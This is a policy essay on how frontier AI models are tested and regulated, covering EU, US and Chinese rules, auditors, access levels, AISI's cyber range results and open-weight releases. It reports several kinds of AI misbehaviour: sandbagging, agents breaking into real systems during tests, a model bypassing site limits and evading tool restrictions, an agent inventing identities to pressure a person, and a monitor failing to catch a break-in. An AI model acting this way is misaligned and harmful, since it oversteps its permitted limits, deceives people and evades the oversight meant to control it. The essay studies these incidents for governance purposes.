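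Old questions can then help to detect cheating. If Larkmoor's model scores 98% on 300 old questions and 88% on 300 new ones of equal difficulty, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Larkmoor has probably trained on the old questions, deliberately or not. Publishing retired questions would also let outside scientists judge how good they were.

When a test measures dangerous abilities, developers may be tempted to aim for a low score. A developer could train its model to do badly at the hospital attack, or a model might recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Keeping the simulations secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to fail them. Testers may recover a hidden ability by training the model further during elicitation, but they can't be sure that they have found everything.

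### Rules or principles

The difference between China's standard and the EU's Code reflects an older argument about how specific regulation should be. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a specific rule, such as an order to follow a particular test protocol, gives developers certainty and is easy to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", can adapt to new models and suits a regulator who doesn't yet know what developers should do, but it gives developers less certainty and costs more to enforce.

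Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch developers closely, and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. The system would probably become more rule-based over time. They assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

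That last assumption depends on having enough capable officials. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter evidently worried about this. In a statement published with the chapter, they backed expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, and called for much faster hiring and higher pay. An understaffed office that has to enforce "appropriate" safety margins will mostly get whatever developers consider appropriate, whereas a junior official can check whether 900 answers out of 1,000 were acceptable.

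A legislature can't set a sensible pass mark for a test that nobody has designed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework on these grounds, because the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits it proposes depend on methods that don't yet exist.

However, legislators can already write firm rules for some of the seven decisions: when tests take place, how many samples the regulator receives, whether failed attempts count, and whether a failure stops a release. Those rules should rarely need changing. The test itself and its pass mark will need frequent changes, so they belong in guidance that a regulator can update within weeks. Schuett and colleagues leave room for this mix, since they accept that some requirements could be specific from the start.

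### Proposals for federal testing in the United States

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring developers to test their models. An early proposal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have to attack models using techniques that at least match those officials expect from real attackers. It would also use blind tests where feasible. A developer that refused to participate could not deploy its model and would face large daily fines.

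By September 2026, members of both parties in Congress wanted to act on AI but couldn't agree on how. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). President Trump also remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

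In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework without legislative text. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards, and government and outside testers would continuously check models against them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with the White House's preference for voluntary standards. Cantwell herself had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards earlier in the year.

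*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | How the government would use the results |
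|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Would have to approve each model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Would set binding standards and could block release |

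The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Obernolte's office promoted that version as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), that version left important details to three sets of regulations, each on a 180-day timetable. The regulations were to cover, among other things, the minimum contents of a safety framework and the licensing of the verification organisations. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

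The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that currently has support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally and again before release, closing the gap in the EU's timing. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have federal evaluators test how well a model can do AI research on its own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

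Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help these bills, but the president could still veto them. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the president's administration does now. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

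Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of the requirements would apply to Larkmoor from September 2028.

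## Choosing who tests and reading the results

The three bills in Congress differ on whether an independent organisation or the government should run tests like the hospital test on Larkmoor's model. Today developers do most of the testing themselves. They also hire outside companies and give government institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements, and the EU can now appoint its own experts.

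| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Knows the model best | Everything |
| An evaluator it pays | Weak, if it needs repeat business | Often specialised, for example in hacking | Whatever the contract allows |
| A government institute, by voluntary agreement | No commercial tie, but needs the developer's goodwill and answers to politicians | Varies with budget and hiring | Whatever the developer agrees to |
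| Experts a regulator appoints | Strongest, if the regulator can find people without ties | Depends on who applies | In the EU, up to everything the developer's staff have |

### The testers' records

Developers sometimes report results that hurt them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. But developers test only for problems they have thought of. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during hacking exercises, and Anthropic disclosed most of these break-ins in July 2026. It admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

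Outside evaluators have caused problems and helped uncover them. An outside partner built the exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. Anthropic's first search of its records found three such incidents. The company discovered a fourth, from January, only while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that is now investigating all four. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

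The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the science ministry, receives models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Country News notes. It builds difficult tests and publishes the results, including embarrassing ones. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking exercise in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but he refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the behaviour and plans an outside review by METR.

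Its American counterpart, CAISI, now called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has become harder to judge. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It is formally independent within the Commerce Department, but its staff now report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The president's order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

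Each institute belongs to a government department and relies on voluntary cooperation, so their legal position doesn't explain why one still publishes and the other has stopped. A legislature that wants a government tester should require it to publish its methods and results, and should protect its director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding.

### Levels of access

A tester's conclusions also depend on how much of the model the developer opens up.

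| Access | What a tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through the public interface | What ordinary users can get the model to do, including by tricking it | What it could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model's full ability, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the filters | Why the model acted as it did |
| Internal records and staff | Near misses, past test results, and whether the developer reported them fairly | Anything the developer didn't record |
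| The weights | Abilities that further training brings out, and patterns inside the model as it works | How the company uses the model |

The first two levels measure different things, and a regulator usually needs both. If Larkmoor's model can shut down the simulated hospital only with its safeguards removed, preventing the shutdown depends on those safeguards, and the regulator should find out how easily someone could defeat them.

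Anthropic's investigation of break-ins by its models shows how deeper access can overturn a conclusion. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real companies because they mistook the targets for simulations, as the models had written in their reasoning. Its researchers then restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded attack, edited the evidence it saw, and observed what it did next. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. A tester who could only ask the model questions would probably have accepted the first explanation.

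Even approved readers can get incomplete records, because developers redact them. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. A rule could require this safeguard, which takes little effort.

Access to weights carries the greatest security risk. The weights of Larkmoor's 400-billion-parameter model would take about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they would fit on a portable drive. A tester can run most of the same experiments on Larkmoor's machines without taking a copy.

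### What the EU can demand

The EU can demand access at all these levels, but not routinely. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the provider's documents and answers don't settle whether the provider has complied with the AI Act. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the model's risks, particularly after an alert from the office's scientific panel. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

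The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the practical rules. Under Article 2, the Commission must specify what access it wants, by what technical means, and by when. It may also set a minimum speed for the model. The access can cover the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, and testers may inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it. Access can include every level the provider gives its own employees.

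The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, Larkmoor could learn the layout of the simulated hospital from its logs and train its next model to pass. But logs also help a developer notice when a model attacks something outside the test, so if the Commission has them switched off, its experts need to monitor the model themselves.

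To assess an expert's independence under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has worked for the Commission before. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. If Larkmoor had hired a security firm in March 2026, the Commission could still appoint that firm in December, but it would have to take the contract into account. A strict ban would be simpler, but it could exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, because AI developers are likely to be their main customers.

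Experts must also declare their interests and protect confidential information. Larkmoor could object to an expert, but the objection would be grounds for ending the appointment only if Larkmoor proved "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert did not qualify.

Under Article 4, the Commission normally invites experts to apply, and it can keep a standing list from which to appoint them without a new competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. These rules are too recent for the experts to have much of a record.

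### Auditors and protection for independent testers

When a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to go easy on it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that suggests how much this matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors filed fewer false reports, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

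A legislature could copy this arrangement for AI. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for their supervision, and a similar charge could pay for state-assigned auditors. The original FRONTIER Act would also have licensed its verification organisations, a step towards a regulated auditing profession. Accounting offers a fuller model. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, barred auditors from selling many other services to the firms they audit, and required the lead partners on each audit to rotate.

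The objection to licensing AI testers is that, unlike accountants, they have no agreed methods. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for misaligned behaviour "still nascent". A licence that prescribed particular tests could lock in poor methods and favour large accounting firms that know little about AI. Rules on conflicts of interest, security and honest reporting would be a safer start, because they don't require a perfect test.

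Developers may need auditors before any such rules exist, because of the Illinois audits and the White House's year-end deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions. If an auditor met no published standard, the public would still have to take the audit's findings on that kind of faith.

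Some useful testers work without a contract. A university researcher who tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may break its terms of use, and the developer could close her account or sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take either step against researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Software security provides a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, though that policy doesn't stop companies from suing them.

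A statute could protect researchers more reliably than developers' promises. It should require researchers to tell the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it, and to delete any personal data they find. It should not excuse harm to outsiders. If a researcher's AI agent broke into a real hospital's computer systems, the hospital should keep its right to sue, because it never agreed to take part.

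### The December test of two OpenAI models

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is a good example for practising how to read a test result. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design.

Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers belong to three separate login systems, for corporate work, management and research, and it encrypts or signs its internal traffic. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. It was told only its goal, which was to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research computers. Earlier AISI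 networks contained a planted weakness for models to find, but this one did not.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

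Several conditions made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, which is right for measuring ability but means the result doesn't show what the public can do with the model. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A team could matter a great deal, because GPT-6 Astra seems to be weaker at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. The model also needed 42 hours for the attack, so an alert team might well have caught it.

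AISI had also misconfigured the network's router, which let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the company and reach protected servers directly. The model could therefore skip the stage of breaking into the computers that face the outside world. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September onwards.

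The router mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and failed every time. AISI could settle the question by correcting the router and repeating the test. At the median cost, 12 more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000 in model usage, which is very little compared with the cost of spending five months building the network.

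Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz reports that better software tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results. Unlike most real networks, the test network also had no forgotten old computers and no employees to deceive. On the other hand, most organisations now rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't include.

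A regulator could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can break into a well-protected network of this kind for a few hundred dollars if nobody is actively defending it. The test doesn't show that a customer could do this with the public version, or that the model would defeat a good security team. If the model broke into a hospital network in the same way, the draft clause for Larkmoor would block the release until new safeguards had withstood the attack.

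AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal. The models' own research and experiments fit this description well. The router mistake weakens the case that they worked from start to finish, so the result supports the rating but doesn't prove it.

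The timing also shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. According to Constantin, AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November. OpenAI launched the model shortly afterwards, and the public learned about the test on 1 December. The delay concealed little in this case, because OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" at launch.

### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

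A model that breaks into a network has shown it can do so under those conditions, but a failure shows only that this attempt didn't work. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI later saw the same model beat its hardened network in every completed run. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the targets differed and AISI's had the faulty router. But a regulator with only Irregular's report would have been much less worried.

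A short time limit can by itself turn a success into a failure. At least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, so AISI would have recorded them as failures if it had stopped every run after a day. A tester with a small budget, or with four days before a launch, might easily set such a limit.

Weak elicitation, such as giving the model poor tools or stopping at the first refusal, has the same effect. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that a model's results can depend strongly on what it believes the test is measuring.

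Sometimes the test is faulty. In some runs of AISI's July exercise, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to think the task had no solution within the rules. If every model fails a test, someone should check whether a human expert can pass it.

A regulator should therefore ask for more detail about a clean result than about an alarming one. For the hospital test, it should ask Larkmoor how long each run lasted, how much it cost, what tools the model had, and how many runs ended because time ran out. If most runs ended that way, Larkmoor should repeat the test with a longer time limit.

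### Safety rules for the tests themselves

Testing a model can harm people who are not part of the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

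The simplest example is a form that a model shouldn't submit. A tester may have good reason to check whether the model will submit it, but on a live website a real agency receives it. The tester could check the same thing on a copy of the website without involving anyone else.

A rule for testers might read:

> The tester shall keep the model off the live internet unless the tester records why the test needs a connection and limits that connection to named sites. Before each test, the tester shall try to reach the internet from the model's environment and confirm that only those sites respond. The tester shall tell the model which systems it may access, and a person shall confirm that the task can be solved within those limits. Software shall block any action outside those limits, stop the run and alert a person. The tester shall notify anyone affected within 72 hours of discovering an incident.

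Testers have already adopted much of this. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. The check from the model's position is the easiest item in the clause to carry out, and it would have exposed the open connection that Anthropic's partner overlooked.

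Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic. AISI had allowed access so that its agents could download tools, as a real attacker would. Testers can partly make up for this with an offline library of common hacking tools, but a model that needs a tool missing from the library may then look weaker than it is.

Monitoring would be a poor substitute for isolation. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 break-in. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

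## Applying the rules to models with published weights

Once Larkmoor publishes its model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes some less obvious effects of publishing weights.

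Anyone with the weights can remove the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text and images. Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless. If Larkmoor finds a fault and publishes a corrected version, each company that built on the old one decides for itself whether to switch.

In return, outsiders can study the model without asking permission. They can retrain it, examine the patterns inside it, compute the token probabilities required for membership tests, and repeat one another's experiments.

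| Tool | What still works | What must happen before publication | What becomes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The training record and public summary | Writing both, since corrections may never reach people with copies | Checking claims about the model's size, design and behaviour |
| Testing | Measuring what the model can do | Any test that could stop the release | Repeat tests by anyone, with further training |
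| Data access | Inspection at the developer, because weights contain no readable copy of the dataset | Removing private data before training, because every copy keeps what the model memorised | Membership tests, and direct searches if the developer also publishes the data |

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU relaxes its documentation rules for some open models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the conditions:

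- **A free licence.** Anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The licence may require credit, and it may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. The developer may also verify users' identities.
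- **No payment.** Charging only large commercial users still counts as payment. So does offering the model solely on a website with paid advertisements, or collecting personal data for anything except security. Optional paid support is allowed.
- **Public information.** The developer publishes the weights, the architecture, and instructions for use that cover the model's abilities and limitations.

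Kimi K3's licence would probably fail, because it requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model.

Suppose Larkmoor publishes its 70-billion-parameter model under a standard open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it would no longer have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. But Larkmoor plans to sell access for a month before it publishes the weights, and the exemption wouldn't apply while customers can get the model only by paying. Larkmoor would therefore have to prepare the full documentation anyway.

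The justifications for the exemption are that open models help research and innovation and that their publication already provides much of the information the documentation rules are meant to secure. Neither justification concerns whether a model can help someone attack a hospital, which is a good reason to end the exemption for systemic-risk models. Larkmoor's 400-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would then need full documentation, risk assessment and testing whatever its licence.

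### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who modifies an open model could become its provider under EU law and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission considers this likely only when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

Suppose a hospital group trains Larkmoor's 70-billion-parameter model on another 20 billion tokens of medical text:

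- original training: 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- one-third threshold: 2.1 × 10^24
- the hospitals' training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^10) = 8.4 × 10^21

The hospitals use about 0.13% of the original compute, so they don't become the provider. They would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and would then have to document only their modification and the data they added. Someone who passed the threshold with the 400-billion-parameter model would also take on the systemic-risk duties, starting with notifying the Commission.

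A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^25 operations for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 for others. For the smaller Larkmoor model, the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^22, which the hospitals would reach with 79 billion tokens. They could avoid this threshold by estimating the original compute from the number of weights, which anyone can count, and Larkmoor's public summary, which lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. These figures put the original training at 4.2 × 10^24 operations or more.

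The one-third rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Reaching the threshold for Larkmoor's smaller model would probably cost millions of euros, while researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still treat someone who published a powerful model with its safety training removed as the provider of that version, if it could identify them.

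Responsibility can also shift when a developer excludes the EU market. If its terms do so clearly, a European company that builds the model into a product there becomes the model's provider. A start-up in Lyon could then have to give the AI Office documentation for a model that it didn't train and knows little about.

### An exemption without open data

Critics object that a developer can qualify for the exemption without giving anyone access to its datasets. Open Future wrote in 2024 that legislators seemed to take openness about data for granted, although Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral's models had been released with barely any information about their training data. It had earlier proposed baseline duties on data governance and documentation for every foundation model, open or closed. The exemption also removes the requirement for a confidential record of the data, so even the AI Office may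 have only the public summary.

Small open projects such as Apertus already publish the best summaries, as the Trinity College grades show, so more paperwork would burden the developers who least need the pressure. But DeepSeek's low grades show that not every open-weight developer documents its data well. A legislature could account for this difference by giving the full exemption only to developers that publish their data or let vetted researchers inspect it. Apertus would keep the full exemption, while a developer with secret data would have to write the same documentation as a closed company.

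### Testing what a hostile user could restore

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested refusals and also tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. To improve its hacking skills, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions.

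The retrained model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one internal test and lost on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, an existing open model. OpenAI concluded that publication would add little to the danger and released the weights.

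The team had not retrained the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But comparing each release with what is already available can justify a long series of small increases. If five developers each publish a model 4 points more dangerous than the last, the total rises by 20 points even though each release adds little. A regulator should therefore also set a fixed limit. It should leave a wide margin below that limit, because attackers will still have the weights when better training methods appear.

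The experiment also included a partial test of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but this had no substantial effect on its biology scores. Removing the dangerous material entirely might work better.

For Larkmoor, the hospital clause would need an addition:

> Before publishing the weights, the developer shall train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, then run the hospital test on that copy. If the copy completes 5 of the attack's 20 steps in any run, the developer shall spend at least €1 million training a second copy to carry out the attack, and test that too. If either copy completes 10 steps, the developer shall not publish the weights.

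Every developer would do the inexpensive part of the testing, and only those with a worrying result would have to do the rest. The original clause allowed a release once new safeguards had withstood the attack, but the addition rules this out for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards.

### Staged release

A developer can also widen access in steps and watch what happens before taking the next one. Larkmoor already plans to sell access before publishing the weights. It could begin with approved testers, and later let customers retrain the model on Larkmoor's servers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that a company can inspect the data customers use for this retraining, but can't do so once they have the weights.

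Anthropic stopped at an early stage of release with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted about five months, because by September Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities.

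In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. The outside testing firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 capable of multi-stage cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model completed 3 of 13 attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it trailed the leading closed ones.

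Larkmoor would have good reason to withhold the weights if a retrained copy failed the hospital test. It should also withhold them if its logs showed that only closing accounts had kept customers from doing serious harm. Sometimes a delay is enough, for example to let software makers fix the flaws that a model can exploit. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience among the factors that determine how dangerous a release is, so a model that is too risky in March might be acceptable in October.

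Withholding a model achieves much less once a similar ability is free to download. After the release of GLM-5.3, withholding another model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview would protect hospitals only slightly. A rule on staged release should therefore require a stated condition for moving to the next stage, such as a date or a completed repair. Without one, a stage could become a permanent ban without anyone having to justify it.

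### Model cards that get lost

Once a model's weights are public, its documentation has to stay with them as they pass from one user to another. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters had fields on safety. Many of the safety sections only warned that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing what the developer had tested. Popular models were not documented more thoroughly than less popular ones.

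Suppose a start-up retrains Larkmoor's model, a hobbyist combines the result with another model, and a clinic downloads the combined model. The model card may describe only the hobbyist's work, so the clinic can't tell whose data or safety training shaped its tool. Something similar happened when Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model.

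Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that puts a model's origins first. It would list the models the developer started from, any models whose output it used for training, and the source of the model's safety training. It would also describe how the model behaved under realistic misuse, such as role-play or a request spread over many messages, and could include benchmark scores.

Another proposal is to add rules on acceptable use to the popular Apache 2.0 licence. Only 106 of the 500 models had such rules, and the standard licence grants such broad rights that a separate acceptable-use policy is hard to enforce. A developer that adopted the new licence would have to keep its restrictions narrow, because it could lose the EU exemption if they were broad.

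Critics may object that developers will flatter themselves on any card and that few people will read it. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers are mostly technical people, and that websites hosting models can check cards and remove repeat offenders. The greater weakness is that a safety card can become separated from its model as easily as the old kind of card. The technical remedy is signed cards that websites automatically carry over to each new version, which Chae and colleagues leave to future work. A hosting site could start by refusing uploads that don't name a parent model, though uploaders could still lie.

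### Chinese models and the House report

Chinese open models now lead the usage rankings on Hugging Face and the model marketplace OpenRouter, according to a US congressional advisory body quoted by The News. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated how American companies use these models, and the committees' Republican chairs published a report on 20 November.

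The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that the models will be harder to remove, since companies can rename them and build them into other products. They cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. They also warn that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and cite public reports that the attacker behind recent breaches at South Korean banks used a DeepSeek model.

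The chairs no longer think it is safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index. The difference matters little for policy, because a hospital that needs a year to replace its old computers is exposed either way.

The evidence that US companies depend on Chinese models is mixed. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months. But IANS also reports that DoorDash could abandon most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to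 China. Beijing can't recall downloaded weights, so a copy keeps working even if the developer changes its terms for newer versions.

The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing them systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product (summarized in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These rules would mostly bind American buyers, whom the US government can regulate more easily than developers in Beijing. A bill of materials would have revealed the origin of Composer 2, but none of these measures would stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3.

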